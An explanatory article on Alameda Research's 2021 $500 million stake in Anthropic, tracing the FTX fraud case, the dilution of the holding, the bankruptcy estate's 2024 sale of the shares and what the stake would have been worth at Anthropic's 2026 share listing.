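# Alameda Research, FTX and the Anthropic stake

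## How Bankman-Fried's trading firm came to fund Anthropic

In October 2021 Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm that Sam Bankman-Fried controlled, invested $500 million in Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company less than a year old. The money made up most of Anthropic's Series B, its second main sale of shares to investors. Thirteen months later Bankman-Fried's businesses went bankrupt, and the shares passed to a bankruptcy estate, which sold them in 2024. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has since become one of the most valuable companies in the world.

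### The trading firm, the exchange and the start-up

Bankman-Fried started out at Jane Street, a quantitative trading firm, and co-founded Alameda in 2017 to trade crypto. Two years later he co-founded FTX, an exchange where customers deposited dollars or crypto and traded with one another. The two companies should have been kept well separated, because an exchange has a duty to keep its customers' money safe, while a trading firm makes money by taking risks with it. But Bankman-Fried controlled both, as Alameda's majority owner and FTX's chief executive.

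Alameda's venture arm, later renamed Clifton Bay Investments, bought stakes in start-ups and reportedly held the Anthropic shares. Most accounts of the deal are unclear about this. Anthropic credited the investment to Bankman-Fried himself, as "CEO of FTX". The technology newsletter Big Technology (2025) wrote that the money came from FTX's coffers, and the crypto news site Unchained called Clifton Bay a subsidiary of FTX. "FTX's stake" is accurate enough for most purposes, but the buyer belonged to Alameda's side of the business, which mattered once prosecutors asked where Alameda had found the cash.

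Bankman-Fried was also one of the best-known donors in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. According to Fortune (2022), effective altruists decide where to put money by trying to maximise utility, so they have tended to rank threats to humanity's existence above all other causes, including climate change. Cutting the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save, on average, 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, and far more if future generations are counted. Many in the movement think a powerful AI whose aims differ from human ones could cause such an extinction, which is why the movement takes an interest in AI.

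Fortune also described a belief that artificial general intelligence could help solve many of the world's other problems. That belief could give a donor who feared AI a reason to own part of a company building it, if the developers promised to be careful.

Dario Amodei led the work at OpenAI on GPT-3, the first capable large language model. In December 2020 he left with his sister Daniela, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and a handful of others, after long quarrels with OpenAI's leaders over issues such as when to release models and how to present the technology to the public. The company they started, Anthropic, dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. Big Technology described a company of 15 to 20 people who worked over Zoom and met for weekly lunches in a San Francisco park. They planned to build leading language models, adopt safety practices that would pressure rivals to follow, and publish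 much of what they learned.

Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, a Series A of $124 million, on 28 May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt (the former chief executive of Google), James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested. Bankman-Fried invested in the following round. Some accounts count him among the first backers, but he is not on Anthropic's list.

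### How the two men came into contact

The fullest recent account of how Bankman-Fried met Amodei comes from an interview with Bankman-Fried, who is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud, published by the *New York Times* on 16 November 2026. According to Grigera Naón's (2026) summary of the interview in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, the two men moved in the same technology circles and shared a worry about powerful AI, and mutual acquaintances put them in touch shortly after Amodei left OpenAI. That would place their first contact in early 2021, well before the investment.

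Amodei gave his account to Big Technology in the summer of 2025. He recalled that Bankman-Fried was bullish on AI and interested in safety, which made him a good fit. Amodei said he had also seen enough red flags to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares, which carry a claim on a company's value but no vote in its decisions. He called what Bankman-Fried went on to do "much, much, much more extreme and bad than I ever imagined."

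Amodei told this story almost four years after the deal and long after a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried, when he had good reason to remember being wary. The profile does not specify the red flags. The terms may also have reflected Amodei's experience at the company he had just left, where he complained that training the models did not give him control over the big decisions. A founder with that experience might well refuse votes to any investor with $500 million. Anthropic has since used non-voting shares with investors it had no reason to distrust. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to list on the stock market, describes a class of these shares held mainly by "strategic business partners." Amodei took the money, but both wariness and a wish to keep control may have led him to limit Bankman-Fried's power.

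### The round and its dates

Anthropic said its Series B raised $580 million and was led by Bankman-Fried. It listed the other participants as Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, Jim McClave, Jaan Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Ellison ran Alameda and Singh was a senior engineer at FTX, so three of the five individuals named, including Bankman-Fried, came from the same group of companies. If Alameda's whole $500 million counted towards the round, it supplied 86% of the money and the other investors put in about $80 million.

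Anthropic wanted the money to build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying and improving the safety of AI models that need a lot of computing power. It had about 40 staff by then. Its published research included attempts to understand how small language models work internally, and methods for making larger ones more helpful and less harmful. Amodei said Anthropic would use the new money to study how the behaviour of AI systems changes with size, including both predictable changes and abilities or dangers that appear without warning.

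The crypto news sites Unchained and The Block dated the purchase of the Anthropic shares to October 2021 when they reported the FTX estate's February 2024 request to a bankruptcy court for permission to sell them. The *Times* similarly gave "late 2021". Many later accounts date the investment about six months too late, to 29 April 2022, when SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reported the announcement. Start-ups often collect a round's money in instalments and announce the round after the last one arrives.

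*Anthropic stock*, a page of funding rounds on Forge, a marketplace for private shares, gives a third date for the Series B, February 2023. Forge works from the charters that companies file, and it lists the round at $981.5 million, with Google's venture arm among the investors. The extra $400 million or so looks like later investment at the Series B price. Forge's $4.02 billion valuation is therefore more than a year too recent to be the one at which Bankman-Fried invested.

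### What Alameda paid, and for how much of the company

Alameda's holding usually appears as 44,539,240 shares. Reports on the court motion gave a percentage but no share count, though the count is consistent with Forge's figures for the whole Series B. Dividing $500 million by 44,539,240 shares gives $11.226 a share, the same price as Forge's $981.5 million for 87,430,352 shares.

The reports on the court motion, the *Times* and Big Technology all say Alameda paid $500 million. Some other reports say $530 million, but that would be $11.90 a share for the same holding, a price that doesn't appear in Forge's list. It is unclear where the additional $30 million comes from.

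Alameda received 13.56% of Anthropic for its $500 million, according to Big Technology; the *Times* rounded this to 13.5%. That price implies that Anthropic was worth about $3.7 billion ($500 million ÷ 0.1356), including the new money. As a rough check, Forge's later valuation of $4.02 billion minus the extra $400 million is $3.62 billion, and $500 million is 13.8% of that.

Bankman-Fried's $500 million investment in October 2021 bought more than 8% of Anthropic. By January 2024 the stake had fallen to 7.84% through dilution, the drop in a holder's percentage when a company issues new shares to others. Many accounts nevertheless state that he bought 8% for $500 million. The mistake is easy to make. In February 2024 The Block mentioned FTX's 8% stake and the 2021 investment in the same sentence. If $500 million had bought 8%, Anthropic would have been worth $6.25 billion in October 2021, well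 above Forge's figure of $4.55 billion for a year and a half later.

Alameda held 44.5 million shares throughout, but its stake fell from 13.56% to 7.84%, which implies that Anthropic's total share count rose from about 328 million to about 568 million. The first and last percentages in the table are reported figures. Those in between were calculated by multiplying the 44.5 million shares by Forge's price and dividing by Forge's valuation. They are approximate because Forge estimates valuations from company charters.

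| Date | Price per share | Value of Anthropic | Alameda's (later the estate's) percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | $11.23 | about $3.7 billion | 13.56% |
| February 2023 | $11.23 | $4.02 billion | about 12.4% |
| May 2023 | $11.23 | $4.55 billion | about 11.0% |
| October 2023 | $30.00 | $14.55 billion | about 9.2% |
| January 2024 | no new price | no new valuation | 7.84% |

Dilution alone did not reduce the value of the stake. Between October 2021 and May 2023, the stake's percentage of Anthropic fell by almost a fifth, but the share price stayed at $11.23, so the stake was still worth $500 million. When the price rose to $30, the same shares were worth about $1.3 billion, even though the percentage had fallen again.

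### What the holder could and could not do

As a non-voting shareholder, Alameda could expect part of the proceeds if someone bought Anthropic, and it would share in the gain if the company went public. It could also try to sell its shares, within the limits of its contract. It could not vote for directors or use a vote to block a merger or a new issue of shares. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law gives non-voting shareholders a vote in a few cases, chiefly when a change to the charter would harm their class of shares. As of 2026, Anthropic describes its non-voting shares as identical to ordinary voting shares except in voting and conversion, though the terms of Alameda's contract may have differed in detail.

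The shares probably came with some protection against loss. Forge lists the Series B as preferred stock with a "1.0x" liquidation preference, convertible one for one into common stock. If Anthropic were sold or wound up, a holder could either take back the original $11.23 a share, ahead of common stockholders such as founders and employees, or convert to common stock for a proportional share of the proceeds. If Anthropic had sold for $1 billion, a 13.56% share would have brought in $136 million, but the preference would have returned the full $500 million. Converting would have paid better only if the sale price were above roughly $3.7 billion. This assumes that Alameda's non-voting shares had the same financial terms as the rest of the series.

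Amodei withheld more influence than 13.56% of the votes suggests, because investors in start-ups commonly vote as a separate group to fill one or more board seats. Anthropic's 2024 charter had a rule of this kind. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, it let a trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, choose first two and then three of five directors, and left the other two seats to certain preferred shareholders and to the holders of voting common stock. Forge counts 48.6 million preferred shares from the Series A, and $580 million at the Series B price comes to another 51.7 million. Alameda held about 44% of the two together. If its shares had carried ordinary votes and a similar rule had applied in 2021, Bankman-Fried would have come close to choosing a director on his own, and Ellison's and Singh's shares would have brought him closer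 still. A lead investor who supplies most of a round would normally expect a seat in any case.

### What the money meant to Anthropic

The $500 million was four times the size of the Series A and about 71% of the total Anthropic had announced raising by April 2022. Anthropic had no product at the time and did not release its Claude chatbot until July 2023. Schmidt, who had invested earlier, told Big Technology that an investor at this stage has "essentially no data" on revenue, market or product and has to decide based on the people.

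Anthropic's team of 40 needed the $580 million mainly for computing power, not salaries. GPT-3 had cost OpenAI tens of millions of dollars to build, and Amodei had been able to use more than half of that company's computing capacity to do it. At Anthropic he had to pay for his own. He told investors that his team could build models as good as the best for a tenth of the cost, but even that would be expensive if each model was to be much larger than the last. Amazon and Google have since invested billions, but neither was on the list of investors that Anthropic published in April 2022.

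It is hard to tell whether Anthropic could have found the money elsewhere. The share price rose from $2.57 in the Series A to $11.23 in the Series B in about five months, but one buyer took most of the Series B, so the $3.7 billion valuation was largely the judgement of Bankman-Fried and his colleagues. The next round gives some idea of what others would pay. In May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT had made language models famous, Anthropic raised $450 million in a Series C from investors including Google. That was less than Alameda alone had invested, and by Forge's figures the new investors paid the same $11.23 a share.

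## The fraud case and Anthropic's search for new investors

On 2 November 2022 the crypto news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet. About 40% of its $14.6 billion in assets was FTT, a token FTX had created. Binance, a rival exchange, announced that it would sell its own FTT, worth about $500 million, and the price collapsed. Customers withdrew some $6 billion from FTX, until it could no longer pay them. On 11 November FTX, Alameda and more than 100 affiliates filed for bankruptcy. John J. Ray III, who had overseen the liquidation of Enron, replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive.

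Banks are known to lend out deposits, so even an honest one can fail in a run. Under FTX's terms of service, however, customers kept title to their digital assets, and Bankman-Fried repeatedly assured them in public that their money was safe. If FTX had kept the deposits, it could have paid back everyone who asked.

### How customers' deposits paid for investments

Commingling, or mixing customers' money with a firm's own, began with dollar deposits. FTX had no bank account in its early days, so customers who wanted to deposit dollars wired them to Alameda, and later to an Alameda subsidiary called North Dimension. FTX credited each customer as if the dollars had reached the exchange, but they stayed with Alameda, which could spend them. An internal FTX account called "fiat@" tracked what Alameda owed, which came to about $8 billion by 2022.

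Alameda could also take money off the exchange. FTX's software normally closed out customers whose losses threatened to push their accounts below zero. In 2019 Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, changed the code to exempt Alameda. Alameda's credit line eventually reached $65 billion, while no other customer had more than $1 billion. Part of this had a legitimate use, because Alameda was FTX's main market maker. It stood ready to buy and sell so that other customers had someone to trade with, and a market maker may need to run a negative balance for a while. But market making did not require $65 billion, or the freedom to withdraw the money and buy shares in start-ups.

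According to the appeals judge Barrington Parker's summary in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026), Wang told the jury that he and Bankman-Fried had built in the "special privileges" together, and that some of the money customers thought they had deposited with FTX "went into Alameda's bank account instead." He said he had understood that this was wrong, because customers had not agreed to it.

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, said it obtained about $14 billion in customer assets, some of which it later repaid. According to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Caroline Ellison Testimony & Transcripts*, she said the money funded trading, investments, political donations, loans to insiders and repayments to lenders. A customer could therefore wire a dollar to an Alameda account, FTX would credit the customer with a dollar that FTX did not have, and Alameda could send the wired dollar to a start-up.

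### Whose money went to Anthropic

It is harder to show that a particular $500 million came from customers. Suppose an account holds $100 million of Alameda's trading profits, another $100 million arrives from customers, and Alameda then spends $100 million. Under a last-in, first-out rule, Alameda has spent the customers' money. Under a first-in, first-out rule, it has spent its own profits, and under a proportional rule, it has spent half of each.

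Peter Easton, an accounting professor, showed the jury an analysis that traced funds through the companies' accounts. Paige Owens, an FBI forensic accountant, testified about the money that went to political recipients. Bankman-Fried's lawyers questioned her about how prosecutors had selected the transactions, the limits of LIFO, and why her analysis could not identify where incoming money had originated, according to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Paige Owens*. Anyone tracing the Anthropic payment would face the same difficulties, and it is uncertain how much of the $500 million came directly from deposits.

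The testimony of Ellison and of Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, bears on the question less directly. Ellison described how she and Bankman-Fried weighed venture investments in 2021, the year of the Anthropic purchase. They considered a bad scenario, with a 10% chance of that outcome or a worse one. She calculated that Alameda could put another $3 billion into ventures with a 3% overall chance of being unable to repay its loans. This assumed that Alameda first converted its loans from Genesis, a crypto lender, to a fixed term, so that Genesis couldn't demand early repayment. Bankman-Fried wanted to go ahead with the investments, but Ellison managed to convert only some of the loans.

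In June 2022, after crypto prices had crashed, lenders recalled their loans to Alameda. It had tied up billions in stakes that it could not sell quickly, and Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried directed her to repay the lenders with customers' money. Even if Alameda bought the Anthropic shares entirely with borrowed money, it later used customers' deposits to repay lenders and kept the shares, so customers in effect replaced the lenders without knowing it. This makes the tracing question less important.

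Singh said he found out in September 2022 that Alameda owed FTX $13 billion, much of it customers' money. He had objected to Bankman-Fried's spending on property, celebrity endorsements and investments. But under cross-examination he admitted taking a $3.7 million loan from FTX for a house after learning of the misuse of deposits.

Ellison, Wang and Singh all testified under agreements with prosecutors, which gave them a reason to blame Bankman-Fried. But Ellison had already blamed him in November 2022, before anyone had been charged. In a meeting that an employee secretly recorded, she told Alameda's staff that the firm had repaid loans with FTX deposits, and when someone asked who had made the decision, she said that Sam had.

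### The dispute over the stake's value

Amazon announced in September 2023 that it planned to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which suggested that the bankruptcy estate's shares might be worth far more than Alameda had paid. Bankman-Fried's trial began on 3 October. About a week later, prosecutors asked the judge, Lewis Kaplan, to keep evidence of the shares' current value from the jury. In a filing quoted in Blockworks' *Could FTX’s Anthropic investment recoup lost billions?*, they argued that this value could show only whether customers might eventually get their money back, which was "immaterial to whether the defendant committed the alleged fraud." Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried’s $500M stake in AI startup ‘irrelevant’, prosecutors say* quotes their further argument that even if the evidence were slightly relevant, it would confuse the jury and waste time.

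The defence replied that prosecutors had made the subject relevant themselves by portraying Bankman-Fried's investments as reckless and asking Ellison about his use of expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. According to Blockworks' *SBF defense petitions court to let them bring up Anthropic investment*, his lawyers wanted the jury to hear, as context for that testimony, that the Anthropic investment had risen in value.

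Two months earlier, in August, his lawyers had argued for nearly the opposite, asking Kaplan to exclude evidence about the bankruptcy and about whether FTX and Alameda were solvent, Fortune (2023) reported. Kaplan let prosecutors present undisputed facts about the bankruptcy because they were closely connected to the alleged crimes. He excluded evidence of the investments' current value. Bankman-Fried was charged with taking the money, and in Kaplan's view nothing that happened afterward was relevant to that charge.

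A later gain does not undo the taking of customers' money, because the customers carried the risk in the meantime. They had never agreed to invest in Anthropic, yet they would have borne the loss if it had failed, while the profit from a success would have gone to Alameda, which Bankman-Fried mostly owned, as long as FTX survived. When Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in March 2024, he compared him to a thief who gambles stolen money in Las Vegas, wins, and expects a lighter sentence for paying it back.

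The defence's best reply is that Bankman-Fried sincerely expected to return everything. Fraud requires an intention to deceive people out of money or property, and a man with that expectation seems less guilty than one who means to keep what he took. The Anthropic stake could support this defence by showing that he bought things of real value. But it is weak evidence of what he believed in October 2021, since nobody then knew what Anthropic would be worth. A lawyer could also make any large portfolio look prudent by picking out its best investment.

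Bankman-Fried's fairer complaint on appeal was that prosecutors had been free to tell the jury that customers' money was gone for good, while he could not show that much of it might come back. Parker assumed, without deciding, that prosecutors had gone too far, but held that the evidence of guilt was so strong that it made no difference.

By then the Supreme Court had made the question of loss much less important. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), it ruled that someone who uses an important lie to obtain money commits fraud even if he doesn't mean to leave the victim poorer. The contractor in that case had won public painting work with false promises about where it would buy its supplies, and it was guilty even though the state got the work it paid for. Under this rule, Bankman-Fried had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their deposits to Alameda, however firmly he believed he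 could return them.

He also argued that many customers had already given up the use of their money for a time, because FTX offered margin trading, in which some customers lend assets to others. Parker accepted that some customers had chosen this, but none had agreed to have their money sent to Alameda under false pretences.

### Bankman-Fried's claim that FTX was solvent

Bankman-Fried still maintains that FTX could have paid everyone. In a post on 6 November 2025, he defined solvency as having "more assets than liabilities" and wrote that the estate had now admitted FTX met this test before, on and after the day it filed for bankruptcy. In June 2026 he again insisted on his innocence in a prison interview (Li, 2026, *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview*). The crypto critic Molly White, in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s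 appeal*, called his definition of solvency a novel one of his own.

White is a little harsh on him. US bankruptcy law also compares what a company owns with what it owes, though it requires a fair valuation of the assets. Ordinary creditors usually care about a different test, which is whether the company can pay its debts when they fall due. FTX plainly failed that test.

FTX's balance sheet from shortly before the bankruptcy, reported by the *Financial Times*, showed $9 billion of liabilities against $900 million in assets it could sell easily, $5 billion in "less liquid" ones and $3.2 billion in private investments. The assets add up to $9.1 billion, so on paper FTX just passed Bankman-Fried's test. But the $5 billion included FTT and another token closely tied to FTX, and nobody could have sold billions of dollars' worth of them during a run. FTT lost 80% of its value on 8 November alone.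 Bankman-Fried's own testimony is also hard to reconcile with his claim. He told the jury that Alameda's assets, less its debts, fell from nearly $10 billion to "only a little bit above" zero when the market crashed that week.

The Anthropic shares could not have covered FTX's shortfall. On 7 November Can Sun, FTX's general counsel, saw a spreadsheet that put it at $7 billion, according to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Can Sun Testimony & Transcripts*. Bankman-Fried asked him for possible legal justifications, and Sun found none that fitted the facts. The whole stake, valued at the $500 million Alameda had paid, would have covered 7% of the shortfall. On appeal, Bankman-Fried pointed out that the stake was eventually worth between $1 billion and $1.4 billion, Courthouse News reported. Even $1.4 billion is only a fifth of $7 billion, and in November 2022 no investor had yet paid more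 than $11.23 a share. Selling a large block of private shares also takes months, and customers wanted their money that week.

Customers' later recoveries don't settle the matter either, because they depended on more than a year of rising prices and on rules that fixed customers' claims at November 2022 values.

The courts have not accepted his arguments. While his appeal was pending, he asked for a new trial in a motion he filed himself, which Bloomberg Government's *Sam Bankman-Fried Attempts to Get a New Trial* (2026) described in February as a long shot. Kaplan denied it in April. On 12 June 2026 Parker and two other judges upheld the conviction and an order to forfeit about $11 billion. In September Bankman-Fried petitioned the Supreme Court. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, he wants it to decide whether evidence of victims' losses belongs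 in cases like his, which would reopen the argument over the Anthropic stake. He has also applied for a presidential pardon. White noted that he had asked for the kind granted after a sentence is complete, which would restore rights such as voting but not release him early.

### Anthropic after the collapse

The bankruptcy took no cash out of Anthropic, because Alameda had already paid for its shares. But Anthropic lost its largest investor, which might otherwise have invested more money.

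Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried, Ellison, Wang, Singh and Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, but nobody at Anthropic. The estate could have tried to recover the $500 million from Anthropic. However, under US bankruptcy law a recipient that gave fair value in good faith can generally keep what it received, and Anthropic had given shares at a price other investors later paid too. A lawyer trying to disprove good faith might have cited Amodei's later remarks about red flags, though he also said he had never imagined anything so bad. The estate had little reason to sue once the shares were worth more than Alameda had paid for them.

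The bankruptcy raised the question of who would end up with such a large part of an AI company. The estate's job was to get the best price for creditors, so it had no particular reason to prefer a buyer who shared Anthropic's views on safety. A rival laboratory, a technology giant or a foreign government's fund might have bid, but none of them could have used the stake to take control, because the shares carried no votes. Observers came to worry more about Anthropic's new investors, who also supplied the computing power it needed. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI.

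### New investors and a smaller percentage

Google was the first big new investor. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that Google had invested about $300 million for roughly 10% of Anthropic. Those figures imply a value of $3 billion, well below what Alameda's purchase had implied in 2021. Forge's figures suggest that the $300 million is too low. The extra $400 million or so that Forge lists for the Series B is almost exactly 10% of Forge's February 2023 valuation of Anthropic. If Google supplied nearly all of that money, the reported percentage was right and Anthropic's share price had held steady through the collapse of its largest investor.

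The venture firm Spark Capital led Anthropic's Series C in May 2023. In September, Amazon committed to invest up to $4 billion, starting with $1.25 billion. Anthropic agreed to make Amazon its main cloud provider and to train models on Amazon's chips, so some of the money would go back to Amazon to pay for computing. In late October, while Bankman-Fried was testifying in New York, news came that Google would invest up to $2 billion more, starting with $500 million.

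The table shows the estate's dilution by round. Its figures for Anthropic's total share count are estimates based on Forge's prices and valuations for 2023 and, in the first and last rows, on the estate's known percentage.

| Date | New money | Total shares | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Alameda, $500 million | about 328 million | |
| February 2023 | Google, $300 million to $400 million | about 358 million | +30 million |
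| May 2023 | Series C, $450 million | about 405 million | +47 million |
| October 2023 | Amazon and Google, first payments | about 485 million | +80 million |
| January 2024 | no new round | about 568 million | +83 million |

The total grew by a factor of about 1.7, which accounts for the fall to 7.84%. The last row is odd because Forge lists no new round between October and January. Amazon and Google had promised $6 billion between them, which would buy 200 million shares at Forge's October price of $30, while their first payments of $1.75 billion would buy only 58 million. The January total may therefore include some shares that the two companies had not yet paid for, and it may also include shares set aside for staff.

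Large investors in start-ups often have the right to buy shares in later rounds to maintain their percentage stake. To still own 13.56% of Anthropic in January 2024, the estate would have needed about 32 million more shares, which would have cost between $365 million and $975 million depending on when it bought them. Ray could hardly have spent that much of FTX customers' money on Anthropic shares while they were still waiting for their deposits.

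## The 2024 sale of the shares and what creditors received

The estate first tried to sell its Anthropic shares in June 2023 but called off the sale that month. FinanceFeeds' *Saudi and UAE investors blocked from FTX’s Anthropic stake sale* attributes the failure to prolonged due diligence, the checks buyers make before investing. The failure was lucky for the estate because the share price rose from $11.23, which investors had just paid in Anthropic's Series C, to $30 by October. At the earlier price, the estate would have recovered only the $500 million that Alameda had spent.

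### Permission to sell

In early February 2024 Ray's team asked John Dorsey, the bankruptcy judge in Delaware, for permission to try again to sell the shares, by auction or private sale. The lawyers kept their "reference price", a benchmark for offers, out of the public filing. They argued that publishing it could discourage higher bids, The Block reported.

According to Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules*, the estate asked to sell the shares in several batches and by different means, at "optimal" times after Anthropic's fundraising. A recent funding round would give the estate and buyers a starting point for negotiating the price.

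A group of customers objected to the sale, arguing that the shares belonged to customers rather than the estate because Alameda had bought them with customers' deposits. US courts sometimes let a theft victim claim whatever the thief bought with the stolen money, including any rise in its value. These customers could have claimed shares worth over $1 billion on that basis, but they would first have had to trace their deposits into the purchase.

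Under their compromise with the estate, the customers let the sale go ahead but kept the right to argue later that the proceeds were theirs. Buyers could then take the shares without being drawn into the ownership dispute. The customers gave up any claim to later gains on the shares, which turned out to be worth far more than the proceeds. Dorsey approved the sale on 22 February, and the estate's bankruptcy plan later settled the wider dispute over who owned FTX's assets.

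### The buyers and the price

The estate reported its first sale in a March 2024 court filing. About two dozen buyers took about 29.5 million shares for $884 million. The largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment Company, bought 16,664,167 shares for $500 million. It is owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer, spent about $100 million. A fund affiliated with the asset manager Fidelity spent $45 million, according to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026). The Ford Foundation was among the smaller buyers.

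By early June the estate had sold the other 15 million shares for $452 million. The largest buyer in that sale was the venture capital firm G Squared, which paid $135 million for about 4.5 million shares.

| Sale | Shares | Proceeds | Price per share | Largest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | about 29.5 million | $884 million | about $30 | ATIC, $500 million |
| By early June 2024 | about 15 million | $452 million | about $30 | G Squared, $135 million |
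| Both | 44,539,240 | $1.336 billion | $30 | |

Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* ("The most regrettable investment in history", 2026) gives the same total, which is about 2.7 times what Alameda paid.

The estate sold at $30 a share, the same price Forge lists for October 2023, so it got no more per share than investors had paid months earlier. Press reports valued Anthropic at $15 billion to $18 billion, which would have made the estate's 7.84% stake worth $26 to $32 a share. Within that range, $30 looks fair, particularly for non-voting shares. But CNBC, in a report that Newsio reproduced, described sovereign wealth funds as "clamoring" for the stake. If demand was that strong, the estate might have been able to ask for more, at least in the second sale.

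The buyers in the two sales paid a total of $1.34 billion for the Anthropic shares. Grigera Naón wrote in *Fortune* that Jane Street spent that much, but it spent $100 million, which would have bought about 3.3 million shares, or 7.5% of the holding. The $35 billion windfall in the article's headline is likewise roughly what the entire holding would have been worth at the top of the price range Anthropic proposed for its flotation.

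### The exclusion of Saudi Arabia

Anthropic had a say in who could buy FTX's shares. Start-ups commonly limit resale in their contracts with investors, and Dario and Daniela Amodei reportedly had a right to object to buyers. On 22 March 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money. One of CNBC's anonymous sources said that executives had cited national security, which The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake but Saudi buyers left out* also noted. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* names Perella Weinberg as the investment bank running the sale.

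The headline of the FinanceFeeds article wrongly says that Anthropic also blocked investors from the United Arab Emirates. The article itself names Mubadala as a possible buyer, and days later Mubadala's subsidiary bought more than a third of the whole holding.

Anthropic has not publicly explained why Abu Dhabi was acceptable and Saudi Arabia was not. Mubadala did have a long record with American regulators. ATIC had helped create GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker that runs a large factory in New York State and supplies the US military. But in 2023 the US government had tightened controls on exports of advanced AI chips to Gulf countries, including both Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, partly because it feared the technology would reach China.

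The shares carried no votes, which made any foreign buyer less worrying, including a Saudi fund. Anthropic must therefore have objected to a Saudi fund for a reason other than voting power. It may have disliked enriching the Saudi government, or feared that a large shareholder would gain informal influence.

### What customers received

Dorsey confirmed the estate's plan for paying creditors on 7 October 2024. The estate expected to distribute between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion, of which the Anthropic shares supplied 8% or 9%. The rest came mostly from crypto, other investments, cash and legal settlements. Customers and other non-government creditors were owed about $11.2 billion. People with claims of $50,000 or less, about 98% of creditors by number, were to receive about 119% of what they were owed. Larger creditors were also to be paid in full, with interest, but in instalments.

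These percentages are of each claim's dollar value on 11 November 2022, the petition date. The court valued one bitcoin at $16,871, so a customer who had one on FTX would receive about $20,000 at 119%. That customer was "paid in full, with interest" in dollars, but when the estate began paying small claims on 18 February 2025, bitcoin cost around $95,000 and the payment would buy only about a fifth of one. Bitcoin has fallen since. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) listed it at $58,787 on 20 November 2026, a price at which $20,000 would buy about a third of a bitcoin.

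Many customers thought this was unfair. FTX's terms of service said that they kept title to their crypto, so they argued that the estate should return their coins or the coins' current value, instead of treating them as lenders who were owed dollars. The date made matters worse because crypto prices were very low that week, partly because of FTX's own collapse.

Dorsey told them that the law did not let him choose another date. Section 502(b) of the US Bankruptcy Code requires a court to fix the amount of a claim in dollars as of the day the company filed for bankruptcy. Customers could have avoided that rule only by showing that they, not the estate, owned the coins. Even then, there were hardly any coins to return. Ray told the court that sentenced Bankman-Fried that FTX's main exchange held 105 bitcoins when he took over, while it owed customers nearly 100,000.

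Valuing all claims on a single date also stops some customers from gaining at others' expense. At the petition price, 100,000 bitcoins were worth about $1.7 billion. At $95,000 each, they would have been worth $9.5 billion, more than half of everything the estate could distribute, and customers who had left dollars on the exchange would have received much less. The rule divided the available money according to what each customer had when FTX failed, and did not make up for what bitcoin holders had lost.

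### The stake at the 2026 share price

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. They were offered at $83, opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). At the closing price, the estate's 44.5 million shares would be worth the much-quoted $43 billion, because each old share has since become ten. Without that adjustment, the calculation gives $4.3 billion.

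Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), a brief news report, carries Anthropic's statement that it split its Class A and Class N common stock ten for one on 17 September. Share prices are consistent with the split. Forge lists a May 2026 funding round at $589.01 a share, or $58.90 adjusted for the split, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed to sell shares to the public for $70 to $78. Without a split, the price would have fallen by more than 85% in under six months while the company's valuation was rising.

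The estate's holding would therefore have become 445.4 million shares, assuming its preferred stock converted to common stock on the usual terms. At $97.17 a share, they would have been worth $43.3 billion, or about 32 times what the estate received.

Some estimates are more than twice as high, because they apply the estate's old percentage to Anthropic's new valuation. EconoTimes multiplied 7.84% by a possible valuation of $1.5 trillion and got $117.6 billion, though it acknowledged that this ignored later dilution. The table compares the methods.

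| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| 44.5 million shares × $97.17, ignoring the split | $4.3 billion |
| 445.4 million shares × $97.17 | $43.3 billion |
| 7.84% × $1.3 trillion | $102 billion |
| 7.84% × $1.5 trillion | $117.6 billion |

Anthropic issued many new shares after the estate sold. The company was worth $1.3 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, according to *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026). At $97.17 a share, that implies about 13.4 billion shares, up from about 5.7 billion in January 2024, adjusted for the split. Had the estate kept its shares, its holding would have shrunk to about 3.3% of the company. Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic* gives a valuation of $1.7 trillion, perhaps because it includes shares promised to staff. At that valuation, the holding would be about 2.5%.

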